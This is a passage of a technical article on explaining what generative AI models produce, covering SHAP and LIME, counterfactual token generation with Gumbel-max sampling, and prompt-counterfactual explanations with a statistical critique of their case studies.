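# Explaining what generative AI models produce: latent-space analysis, probabilistic attribution and prompt-based methods

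## How generative models produce an output, and what older explanation methods assume

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other content by sampling from a probability distribution learned from a large collection of examples. Familiar cases are ChatGPT for text and Stable Diffusion for images. Explaining such a model's output means giving an account that a person can follow and check of why the model produced that output rather than another.

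Research on explainable AI developed around classifiers, programs that take an input and return a label, such as "refuse" for a loan application. The best-known explanation methods assume that there is a label to explain, and researchers have had mixed results applying them to generative models. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how a generative model produces its output.

### Three ways of generating

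Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so that each token the model has written becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

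p(x₁, …, x_T | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

where x₁ is the first token of the response and T the number of tokens. Sampling means picking each token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that after the words "Your loan application is" the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.6, "refused" 0.3 and "incomplete" 0.1. Sampling then yields "refused" in about three runs out of ten, and the rest of the letter builds on that word.

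Operators usually adjust the distribution before the draw. Temperature rescales it, so at a temperature of 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) defines top-p sampling as restricting the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. With p at 0.8, "incomplete" can no longer be drawn.

Even if each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9 when the software picked it, the probability of the whole response would be 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. The same prompt could have led to a great many other responses, and chance is part of the reason it led to this one.

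Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two older families of image generator, draw all their random numbers at the start. These numbers form the latent code, which a network turns into an image in a single pass. A variational autoencoder learns to do this with an encoder, which compresses each training image into a code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the code. A term in the training objective also pulls the codes towards a known distribution, so that the decoder can later generate new images from codes drawn from that distribution. A generative adversarial network has no encoder. Its generator turns random codes into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator mistakes for real. In the simplest designs of both families, the same code always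 gives the same image.

Diffusion models start from noise and remove it over many steps. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, a survey of the field, sets out the standard version. Training first runs in the wrong direction: it takes a real image x₀ and adds a little noise, again and again, until nothing recognisable remains. Each step follows the rule

q(x_t | x_t₋₁) = N( √(1 − β_t) · x_t₋₁ , β_t · I )

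or in words: shrink the previous image slightly, then add bell-curve noise with variance β_t to every pixel. If β_t were 0.02 throughout, about 0.004% of the original image's strength would survive a thousand steps. The network learns to reverse these steps. To generate, the software draws pure noise and applies the learned reverse step until an image emerges, usually adding a little fresh noise along the way, so chance enters throughout. Text-to-image systems also feed an encoded form of the prompt into the process to steer it. (Some newer text models work on a similar plan, filling in masked words over many steps.)

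### Activations, latent space and faithful explanation

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers, called vectors. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position while the network processes an input. A model's latent space is the space of internal vectors from which it produces its output. For an image generator, this usually means the space of codes from which the software samples, and for a language model it means the space of activations. Vectors carry more information than raw tokens. Two vectors can be more or less alike, whereas two tokens, as Schneider points out, are either the same or different. It may also be possible to read an attribute such as sentiment from a vector. But the directions in this space have no labels, because their meanings were learned in training and not designed.

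Attribution means dividing responsibility for an output among parts of the prompt, earlier steps or training examples, usually by giving each a score. Like any explanation, these scores can be judged on whether they are faithful, meaning they match what produced the output, and whether they are plausible, meaning people find them convincing. Schneider lists both among the qualities an explanation should have, but an explanation can easily have one without the other. If a bank's model refuses people mainly because of their postcode and the explanation cites their income, most readers will accept the explanation even though it is false.

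An implausible explanation can also describe a model accurately. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, the paper's method attributed the prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. The explanation still fits the training data well, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. It was useful because it gave reason to expect that the classifier would fail on other text.

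### LIME and SHAP on a loan decision

Ribeiro and colleagues used their own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both methods can work without access to the model's internals, by changing the input, measuring how the prediction changes, and using those changes to score each input feature.

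A hypothetical loan model returns the probability of refusal for an applicant with two relevant features, high debt and a short employment record. "Withholding" a feature means replacing it with values from other applicants and averaging the resulting probabilities.

| What the model receives about the applicant | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 |
| High debt only | 0.50 |
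| Short employment only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

SHAP explains how the prediction gets from the base value, 0.20, to the actual value, 0.80. The difficulty is that the features interact, so the credit depends on the order in which one adds them. Debt raises the probability by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second. SHAP averages over the orders and gives debt 0.40. Employment adds 0.10 or 0.30, and gets 0.20. The base value and the two scores add up to 0.80 exactly. With n features the general formula, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, is

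φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model receives only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive scores with three properties: they sum to the prediction, they give nothing to a feature that is absent, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution equal or larger in every combination.

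LIME switches features off at random, collects the model's predictions for the altered applicants, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to applicants who resemble the real one. The linear model's coefficients are the scores that LIME gives as its explanation. If every switched-off feature halves an altered applicant's weight, the four predictions in the table give debt a coefficient of 0.43 and employment 0.23, on top of a starting value of 0.11. These sum to 0.78, slightly below the true 0.80, because a linear model like this cannot capture the interaction between the two features. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the linear model is accurate near the case being explained, and they concede that a model which is very non-linear even there may have no faithful linear explanation.

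So two respectable methods give slightly different answers about a model with two features, and on real models the gap is often much wider. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order. The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that scores mean little unless those assumptions are reported with them. All of this concerns classifiers and similar predictors, which researchers built these methods to explain.

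### Where generation breaks the assumptions

LIME and SHAP, used in this way, rest on three assumptions about the thing they explain:

- there is one number to explain;
- the model returns the same output each time it receives the same input;
- the parts of the input can be removed separately.

The loan model satisfies the first two. Now suppose the bank replaces it with a language model that reads a prompt containing the applicant's details and the bank's instructions, then writes the decision letter.

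SHAP explains a single number, but the loan letter has a verdict, a tone, a set of stated reasons, a length and perhaps an error about the applicant's salary. Schneider compares the amount of information in each kind of output: a yes-or-no classifier produces a single bit and a classifier with many classes a few dozen at most, while generated text or images run to thousands or millions of bits. To apply SHAP, a user must therefore first reduce the letter to a number. Naudot and colleagues, who adapted SHAP to language models, suggest scoring the text's sentiment or its similarity to the letter that the full prompt produced; their own experiments use similarity. Either choice is legitimate, but the SHAP scores then explain only the sentiment or the similarity. A letter that grants the loan and a letter that refuses it may share most of their wording, so a similarity measure could treat the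 difference between them as minor, even though the applicant cares most about the verdict.

Older explanation methods assume that **the same input always gives the same output**, but one prompt to a language model can give different outputs. *Explainability in Generative AI*, a small 2025 review by Kumarage and Saarela, names this as a main reason why the older methods transfer badly. In the loan table, the prediction for "high debt only" enters the SHAP calculation twice, once as the result of adding debt and once as the starting point for adding employment. A classifier gives the same number both times, so the two uses cancel when the scores are summed. If the number is instead sampled afresh for each use, it might be 0.50 the first time and 0.60 the second. Debt still gets 0.40, but employment gets 0.15, so the scores sum to 0.55 instead of the 0.60 gap they should account for. Naudot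 and colleagues prove that, with fresh samples, the scores are not guaranteed to add up.

The paper's remedy is to store the first output for each combination of prompt parts and reuse it. This restores the guarantee but arguably does less to improve the explanation, since a second run would store different outputs and produce different scores. A part of the prompt with no influence can also get a nonzero score by chance, because the rule that such a part gets zero holds only if the measured outputs happen to agree in every comparison. Averaging many samples for each combination reduces the noise, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. A prompt of 20 sentences has over a million combinations, and each one requires at least one run of the model. The paper also offers a variant that needs fewer runs because it works through the prompt in a sliding window of neighbouring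 parts, but this gives up both the correct total and the guarantee that equal contributors receive equal scores.

An operator can also switch sampling off so that the model always picks the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable, at least in principle. But if the bank generates its letters with sampling on, an explanation produced with sampling off describes a setting the bank didn't use for the applicant's letter.

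**Inputs that can be removed separately.** Even the loan model's inputs can be removed separately only approximately, because debt and employment tend to go together. If SHAP fills in a missing debt value from all other applicants, it tests combinations of debt and employment that rarely occur. If it uses only applicants with a similar employment record, it can attribute some of debt's effect to employment. Sarpong and Commey note that the two procedures give the same result only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second procedure and allow the first as an approximation.

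The problem is far worse in a prompt. Deleting "not" from "Do not mention the applicant's debt" reverses the instruction. Deleting a noun may leave a string of words that nobody would type, and we may learn little from the model's response to it about how the model responds to normal prompts. Even an empty prompt is a valid input, and Naudot and colleagues have to use the model's response to it as their base value. Some properties of an input also have no separate location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no method can explain by switching patches of the picture on and off. The formality of a prompt is probably another such property.

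Language models also pose a problem that classifiers do not. When a model generates its fiftieth token, its input includes the 49 tokens it has already written, which themselves depended on the prompt. If one removes a phrase from the prompt but keeps those 49 tokens, the input becomes a combination that the model might never have produced. If one lets the model write them again, the new output may have no token comparable to the original fiftieth. For an image generator that works from a random code, the input has no meaningful part to remove, because a single number in the code does not represent anything on its own.

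The older methods can still be useful for generative models, but someone has to decide which number stands for the output, how to treat the randomness and what counts as removing part of a prompt. These choices can change the explanation of the same letter.

### Two surveys of the field

Schneider gave the earlier general statement of the problem in a survey based on a literature search in February and March 2024. He mostly tries to work out what explanations of generative models should do. One of his more useful ideas is output scope, meaning whether an explanation covers a single attribute of the output, such as the tone of a text, or all of them. Attribution has a narrow scope, since a map of scores typically explains one attribute at most. Schneider also classifies methods by the access they require. Most need access to the model's internals, but the firms that sell the most widely used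 models generally let outsiders see only inputs and outputs. He reports that little is known about which aspects of a text or image an explanation should address.

In *Explainable Generative AI* (January 2026), Kumarage and Saarela counted which explanation methods researchers had used. They searched six academic databases, found 261 records and kept 63, of which 18 were reviews and 45 were primary studies. In most of the primary studies, researchers modified an older method or combined several. Unmodified older methods, chiefly LIME and SHAP, were the next most common, and new methods were rare. One of the new methods was Concept Lens, a tool for inspecting how directions in an image generator's latent space change its pictures.

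Some of the studies that use older methods do not test them on generation. In one, a researcher applied LIME and SHAP to a language model that he had fine-tuned to detect online harassment. Another used Grad-CAM, which highlights influential regions of an image, on a program that tells synthetic pictures from real ones. In both cases the output to be explained is again a label, so the difficulties with prompts and sampling largely disappear. Success on these tasks is weak evidence that the same method could explain a generated essay.

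The evidence for the quality of the explanations is weak. Studies most often reported a metric, but Kumarage and Saarela found that many of these metrics measured the model's performance, such as its accuracy, rather than the quality of the explanation. Other studies relied on informal inspection. The review lists thirteen studies whose techniques had no evaluation, although two of them also appear in its list of studies with metrics. User surveys were rare.

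One set of figures in the review is best not used, because its numbers and percentages don't match. The review counts 43 techniques that apply to AI in general and 28 that apply only to generative models, but reports their shares as 53.3% and 46.7%. Out of 71 techniques, the shares would be about 61% and 39%, and the review doesn't explain the difference.

The search also ended in April 2025 and left out preprints, where much of this research first appears, as the authors acknowledge. It required a paper to use a phrase such as "explainable AI" together with one such as "generative AI", so it would have missed a paper on the interpretability of language models that used neither. The scarcity of new methods it found is good evidence about the peer-reviewed literature under those two labels up to spring 2025, but it doesn't show that methods made for generative models did not exist.

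Kumarage and Saarela conclude from their results that the field needs methods that deal directly with the generative process. In a single sentence, they suggest "latent-space reasoning, probabilistic attribution, or prompt-based interpretability mechanisms" as a direction for research, but they don't define any of the three. They cite two works there, the paper on Concept Lens and an essay by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, which they elsewhere associate with showing users how other people have interacted with a system. As they describe them, neither work is a method for attributing probabilities. The three names are better understood as headings for grouping existing work than as established techniques.

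The first of the names is also ambiguous. The review cites Concept Lens, so it probably uses the name for a way to explain an output to people through directions or regions of the model's latent space. Latent-space analysis is a clearer term for that. Elsewhere in AI research, latent reasoning means that a model carries out its intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of writing the steps in words. People can apply latent-space analysis to a model that does no latent reasoning, and a model that does reason this way gives its users fewer written steps to read.

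## Deciding what is to be explained

Before choosing a method, the person explaining an output has to decide which fact about it to explain. That fact is the explanation target. Suppose a language model receives the prompt "Write a short story about an old sailor" and returns a story in which the sailor drowns. Suppose also that, over many runs, 70% of its stories for this prompt are sad, compared with 40% when the word "old" is removed. Whether these figures support the claim that the sailor drowned because of the word "old" depends on the explanation target.

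Let x be the prompt with "old", x′ the prompt without it, and y the story. There are at least five possible targets, each with its own score:

- the exact response: log p(y | x), the log probability of this story, word for word;
- a contrast between two responses: log p(y | x) − log p(z | x), where z is some other story;
- a property of the outputs: P(sad | x), the total probability of all sad stories;
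- the whole distribution: a distance between p(· | x) and p(· | x′);
- one sampled output with its random draws held fixed: whether the story is still sad when the software reuses the same random numbers with x′.

### Scores that need only probabilities

Suppose the log probabilities of the drowning story's tokens add up to −180 with "old" and −186 without it. The word then makes this story e⁶, or about 400, times as probable. That figure is precise for this one story, but we learn little from it about sadness. The probability of this story is the probability that the model writes a sad story, times the probability of this one among the sad ones. The gain of 6 therefore splits into log(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 for the larger share of sad stories and 5.44 for everything else in the text that "old" makes more likely, such as a white beard in the second sentence. Methods that divide a response's log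 probability among the parts of the prompt therefore explain details such as the beard as well as the drowning.

A contrast can remove much of this. Let z be a story that matches y word for word until the last paragraph, where the sailor gets home. The shared tokens have the same probability in both stories and cancel, so the description of the beard doesn't affect the comparison. If the two endings are equally probable without "old", and drowning is three times as probable as getting home with it, the word has raised the log odds of drowning by log 3, or about 1.1. So "old" favoured drowning over this homecoming. If z instead ended with the sailor retiring to a cottage, the same word might well favour the happy ending.

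To make a claim about sad stories in general, one has to score stories for sadness. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, give a good reason for scoring outputs. A counterfactual explanation usually names a change to the input that would change the output, but rerunning the same prompt can also change the output. They therefore ask how a change to the prompt affects the probability that the output has some characteristic, as judged by a classifier. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all sad stories, so in practice one estimates the total from a sample. With 100 stories from each of two prompts, the standard error of the difference between their shares of sad stories is about 0.07, so a difference of 0.3 is easy to detect. Any mistakes the classifier makes about sadness carry over into the explanation.

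The property score supports the statement that "old" raised the chance of a sad story by 30 percentage points. But this story might still have been sad without the word, since 40% of stories are sad anyway.

A common measure of the effect on the whole distribution is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two prompts give to any set of stories. The sad stories are one such set, so the distance here is at least 0.3. It may be close to 1 if "old" changes a few words in almost every story. Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the gain in log probability, which was 6 for the drowning story, over stories sampled with "old". A large distance shows that the word affects the stories, but not how. A distance of zero is more informative because it rules out any effect on the probabilities, including the probability of a sad ending.

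### Holding the random draws fixed

None of these scores says whether this particular story would have been sad without the word. To answer that, one has to separate the model's probabilities from the random numbers that turned them into a text, then change the first and keep the second. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed a way of doing this for medical treatment policies. They wanted to know which patients who died would have lived under a different policy. (A structural causal model writes each variable as a fixed function of its causes and some independent noise.)

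The same technique works for picking a token:

1. For each token t in the vocabulary, draw a number u between 0 and 1 at random and compute g = −log(−log u), which follows a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel.
2. Add g to the log probability of t.
3. Pick the token with the highest total.

This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. All the chance is now in the g values, and everything else is arithmetic. To see what that makes possible, shrink the sailor's story to a single token, "sad" or "happy":

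| | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw g | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total with "old" | log 0.7 + 0.20 = −0.16 | log 0.3 + 0.50 = −0.70 |
| Total without "old" | log 0.4 + 0.20 = −0.72 | log 0.6 + 0.50 = −0.01 |

With the same draws, the story is sad with "old" and happy without it, so this sad story depended on the word. If the draw for "sad" had been 1.50, the story would have been sad with or without the word. Of the draws that give a sad story with "old", 43% give a happy one without it.

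For a real text the procedure repeats at every token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) saves the state of the random number generator at each step, so that the same draws can be reused after an earlier word is changed. In the main example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island and ends up without her crew or her family. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and reused the draws. The second sentence stayed the same and the third began the same way, but then the stories diverged. In the new one, Maeve is reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words. These are single stories, so they don't show that the name Maeve makes stories happier in general.

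Chatzi and colleagues also tested the method on 2,000 prompts and two models. Text regenerated with the saved draws stayed closer to the original than text regenerated with fresh ones, as expected from the method's design. In another test, the Llama model invented census records in which men and women had the same median income. When the researchers changed a person's sex and kept the draws, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the two medians would not have shown this, although fresh samples with the sex changed could also have revealed the average effect.

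Usually nobody has saved the draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) infers them from the text. If "sad" won, its total must have been the highest, which limits the possible draws. The method first samples the winning total from a standard Gumbel distribution. It then samples each losing total from that token's own Gumbel distribution, cut off at the winner's value, and subtracts the log probabilities to recover the draws. Suppose the totals are 0.90 for "sad" and −0.60 for "happy". The draws are then 1.26 and 0.60, the totals without "old" are 0.34 and 0.09, and the story stays sad. Another sample may give a happy story, so the method gives only a probability that the story would have stayed sad. It also needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, which a reader with only the text does not have.

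The same method can test a change to the model rather than to the prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the parameters of GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then used the edited model to generate a counterfactual for each of 75 texts that had placed the museum in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome. Other details also changed. In one text, the Louvre's stated founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

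### Why the probabilities do not settle the answer

The figure of 43% depends on how the software samples. Inverse-transform sampling, a common alternative to Gumbel-max, lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability. It then draws a single random number and returns the option whose segment the number falls in. If "sad" always comes first, the story is sad when the number is below 0.7 with "old" and below 0.4 without it. Out of every 70 sad stories, 30 would have been happy without the word, again 43%.

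If the sampler instead puts the more probable option first, nothing changes with "old". Without it, "happy" comes first and covers 0 to 0.6, and "sad" covers the rest. Only numbers between 0.6 and 0.7 now give a sad story both times, so 60 of every 70 sad stories produced with "old", or 86%, would have been happy without it. Both samplers produce 70% sad stories with "old" and 40% without, so running the two prompts and counting the sad stories cannot distinguish them.

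No sampler with these shares can give less than 43% or more than 86%, so the shares alone tell us only that the figure for a randomly chosen sad story lies in that range. The range can be narrower in other cases. For example, if the model never wrote a sad story without "old", every sad story would have needed the word, whatever the sampler.

Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with four outcomes. A change of treatment lowers the probability of outcome 1 from 0.25 to zero, leaves outcome 2 at 0.25, lowers outcome 3 from 0.30 to 0.25 and raises outcome 4 from 0.20 to 0.50. If outcome 2 occurred under the original treatment, inverse-transform sampling with the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 implies that outcome 3 would have occurred under the new one. Swapping 3 and 4 in the order changes the answer to outcome 4. The first answer is odd, because outcome 3 became less likely while outcome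 2 did not. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a rule called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can switch to an alternative only if the change multiplied the alternative's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this rule.

The rule fixes the answer at 43% when there are only two outcomes, but it isn't enough to fix the answer for a whole vocabulary. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) cites proofs that many causal models obey the rule yet can give very different counterfactuals. It treats the extra constraints that Gumbel-max brings as a side effect of modelling a language model as deterministic. Ravfogel and colleagues argue for Gumbel-max on the grounds that, if a choice comes from adding independent noise to a score for each option, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed for human judgement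 in 1927, then only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. They present this mainly as an appeal to precedent, but a precedent from human choice is weak evidence about how a company's sampling software works.

The choice of sampler can greatly affect how often two runs with shared randomness pick the same token. The highest possible rate is one minus the total variation distance between their token distributions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) gives an example where the distance is 0.18, so agreement could reach 82%. With a sampler that sorts its vocabulary by probability, the runs agree only 8.6% of the time. Altering the probabilities in a different way, at the same distance, raised agreement to 32%. The paper presents these figures as illustrations, not as estimates for any deployed system.

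If an operator has recorded both the sampling code and the random draws, there is a definite answer about what that software would have written. The answer may still depend on the order in which an engineer numbered the vocabulary, which is probably not what someone asking about the sailor had in mind. If a researcher has to infer the draws, the answer holds only for the sampler they assumed.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to fixing the random draws used to sample tokens. In their example, a model playing a game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the draws makes the model more likely to pick "2" again, although hiding was cautious and facing the lion would be reckless. They instead label each action by its meaning, infer the noise behind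 the label, and choose an action that fits the label that this noise produces in the new scene. In tests on a text game and two writing tasks, they report that this preserved meaning better than the token method did. But the method is built to preserve meaning, so this result doesn't show that it recovers what the sampler would have done, and someone still has to choose the labels.

### Whether a chance event can have an explanation

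Philosophers of science disagreed about a similar problem long before language models existed. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation must show that the event was highly probable. On this view, an output with probability 0.7 is a doubtful case, and a happy story from the prompt with "old", which has probability 0.3, has no explanation.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1969 that a chance process explains its improbable results as well as its probable ones, since we understand both by understanding the process. Wesley Salmon argued that a factor belongs in an explanation when it changes the probability of the outcome. Most people who take vitamin C recover from a cold within a couple of weeks, but the vitamin doesn't explain their recovery if they would have recovered just as often without it. The word "old" meets Salmon's criterion because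 it raises the probability of a sad story from 0.4 to 0.7. It also belongs in the explanation of a happy story, even though it made that story less likely. In 1978 Peter Railton proposed deriving an event's probability from an account of the mechanism and then adding that the event happened. For the sailor, that means describing the model, the prompt and the sampling rule, deriving 0.7, and noting that this run produced a sad story.

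David Lewis accepted in "Causal Explanation" (1986) that we can explain a chance event by describing its causes. He denied that we can explain why it happened rather than the alternative, because the same causes would have preceded either one. "Old" helps to explain why the story was sad, but nothing in the prompt or the model explains why this run gave a sad story when three in ten runs of the same prompt do not. A contrast score doesn't solve this problem, because it explains why one ending was more likely, not why it was drawn. Most software uses a deterministic random number generator, so there is an earlier difference between a sad run and a happy one, but knowing that the generator returned 0.31 instead of 0.85 would help almost nobody.

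*Explainable Generative AI* comes close to Railton's position and goes further. It argues that an explanation should show how probabilities, latent variables and sampling produce a family of plausible outputs, and should not try to give the causes of a single one, although its introduction lists "why a particular token was generated" among the things to explain. This restriction seems right for the random draw but too strict for everything else. That "old" raised the chance of a sad story is a fact about both the mechanism and the prompt that led to this story.

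The question has practical importance when an output affects someone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. Three conditions have to hold:

- an organisation using the system took the decision on the basis of its output;
- the system counts as high-risk under the Act;
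- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so the bank's loan letter could qualify, but the sailor's story could not. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, with no separate date for Article 86. Legislators have since changed the timetable for high-risk systems. The Article 86 right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so anyone relying on it would need to check the amended text.

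Goethals and colleagues assume that the system's "role" includes why it produced an output with a particular characteristic for the person concerned. This reading is reasonable, but it comes from researchers, not a court, and the passage they quote does not mention probabilities or sampling. Suppose the bank's model refuses the applicant in 70% of runs when the prompt mentions a short employment record, and in 40% when it doesn't. The bank can truthfully say that the short employment record raised the chance of refusal by 30 percentage points. But that explanation omits that three runs in ten with the same details would have approved the loan. The applicant might reasonably see that variation as grounds for challenging the procedure.

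## Changing the prompt and counting what the model then does

In the sailor example, someone had already guessed that "old" was the word to test. More often one starts with a prompt and an unwelcome property of the outputs, and has to find the words responsible. One way to do this needs only the model's text, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities and internals are hidden:

1. Choose a property and a classifier that detects it.
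2. Sample many outputs for the prompt and compute a score, such as the share of outputs with the property.
3. Hide part of the prompt, sample again and recompute the score.
4. Keep the smallest sets of parts whose hiding brings the score below a chosen threshold.

Goethals and colleagues worked out this procedure and call its results prompt-counterfactual explanations.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

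The paper identifies four difficulties in adapting counterfactual explanations from classifiers to generative models. Classifying many sampled outputs addresses two of them, the output's complexity and its randomness. The other two concern the prompt. Older methods treat a text as an unordered set of words, and someone has to decide what replaces the hidden words and in what order to search the combinations. The paper mostly leaves these choices to the user, who can replace words, sentences or whole documents with a blank, a synonym or nothing.

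Their introductory example uses GPT-2, an early language model, and the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, the sentiment of the stories varied widely but was negative on average. When "horrible" was removed, the average rose above zero, so the explanation is that the average would have been positive without that word. But many of the stories written without it were still negative. A user who wanted very negative stories to be rare would have received a different explanation, or none.

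The algorithm first scores the full prompt and stops if the score doesn't exceed the threshold. It then masks one word at a time with underscores and runs the model again. Any word whose masking brings the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself. The algorithm combines the remaining words into pairs and then larger sets, skipping any set that contains an explanation it has already found. In the case studies, it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

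An explanation that names two words together differs from two explanations that name one word each. In "Write a grim, hopeless story", either adjective may be enough to keep the stories sad, so masking one changes little and both must be masked to make the stories less sad. If masking "grim" alone had that effect, the sadness would depend on that word, given the rest of the prompt.

Goethals and colleagues suggest that when the algorithm finds nothing, the behaviour may come from the model rather than the wording. The search may also have run out of time before trying every combination.

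### Three case studies

The case studies used two small open models, Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B.

| Property of the output | Prompts | Parts masked | Samples per version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | News headlines | Words | 10 | 5 in 10 |
| Toxic | Unfinished sentences | Words | 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Negative sentiment | Long story prompts | Sentences | 10 | Average of 0 |

For the first study, the researchers chose headlines that the models usually continued with articles a classifier labelled right-leaning. One was "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", which scored 8 out of 10 on both models. On Llama, masking "RFK" alone, or "accusation" and "after" together, lowered the score to 3. On OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat", "accusation", "challenges" or "to" alone lowered it to 0 or 1.

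The researchers then took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts. They picked the 100 headlines with the most of these words from those they had not yet analysed. Of the articles OLMo wrote for these headlines, 49.8% were right-leaning, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. The difference may partly reflect subject matter, since a headline that mentions Netanyahu is about Israel. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the share to 31.4%. This is better evidence that the wording matters, but the researchers did not try synonyms for other words in the same headlines.

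The sentiment study includes such a comparison, and the result is less impressive. The original prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations identified lowered it to 0.28, and paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Paraphrasing random sentences therefore achieved most of the improvement. Some of the random sentences were also in the explanations, which would narrow the gap between the two results, and the model that wrote the paraphrases may have made them more positive, as Goethals and colleagues point out.

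In the toxicity study, most prompts never produced toxic text, but one did so in 27 of 100 runs on Llama and 3 of 100 on OLMo. The researchers also tested whether explanations could help people who look for a model's weaknesses before release. Another model wrote new prompts around five words drawn from the explanations, and 3.0% of OLMo's outputs were toxic. When the five words came from anywhere in the prompts that most often led to toxic text, 2.3% were toxic. If each method had 100 prompts, as the description suggests, the standard error of this 0.7-point difference is about 2 percentage points, so the study doesn't show that the explanations helped.

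### How often chance alone produces an explanation

Goethals and colleagues write that their explanations are correct because masking the words did change the outputs. But with ten samples, a score can fall below the threshold by chance.

Suppose a ten-word prompt produces right-leaning articles with a true probability of 0.8, and that masking any of its words makes no difference. The number of right-leaning articles in ten runs then follows a binomial distribution. The probability of four or fewer is

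P(X ≤ 4) = Σ (from x = 0 to 4) C(10, x) × 0.8ˣ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ˣ ≈ 0.006

and if the ten tests are independent, the probability that at least one word passes is 1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰, or about 6%. At a true rate of 0.6, each word has a probability of 0.166 of passing, and the chance of at least one false explanation is about 84%.

Two features of the study make the problem worse. The algorithm as written requires a score below the threshold, but the published results also include words that scored exactly 5 out of 10. Under that looser rule, the figures become 28% and 99%. The algorithm also tests pairs of words when too few single words pass. Testing all 45 pairs as well, under the strict rule, raises the 6% to about 30%.

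A high initial score doesn't rule this out either. A prompt with a true rate of 0.6 scores 8 or more out of 10 in about one sample in six, and the researchers selected prompts for their high scores. Rescoring the original prompt on fresh samples before comparing anything with it would help.

Increasing the number of samples to 100 per version, with a threshold of 50, lowers the 84% to about 16%. Rare properties need even more samples. If 6% of a prompt's outputs are toxic, masking a word that has no effect still leaves fewer than 5 toxic outputs in 100 about 28% of the time.

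The other standard remedy is to compare each masked prompt with the original and require stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 for ten words. Fisher's exact test then calculates how often a gap at least as large would arise if the twenty outputs were split into two groups at random. If the original prompt scores 8 out of 10, a masked version must score 0 or 1 to pass a one-sided test. All five of OLMo's words for the RFK headline pass, but "RFK" on Llama, at 3 out of 10, does not. It may still matter, since ten samples can confirm only very large effects. With 100 samples of each version, a fall from 80 to 60 would pass.

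### A test that needs no classifier

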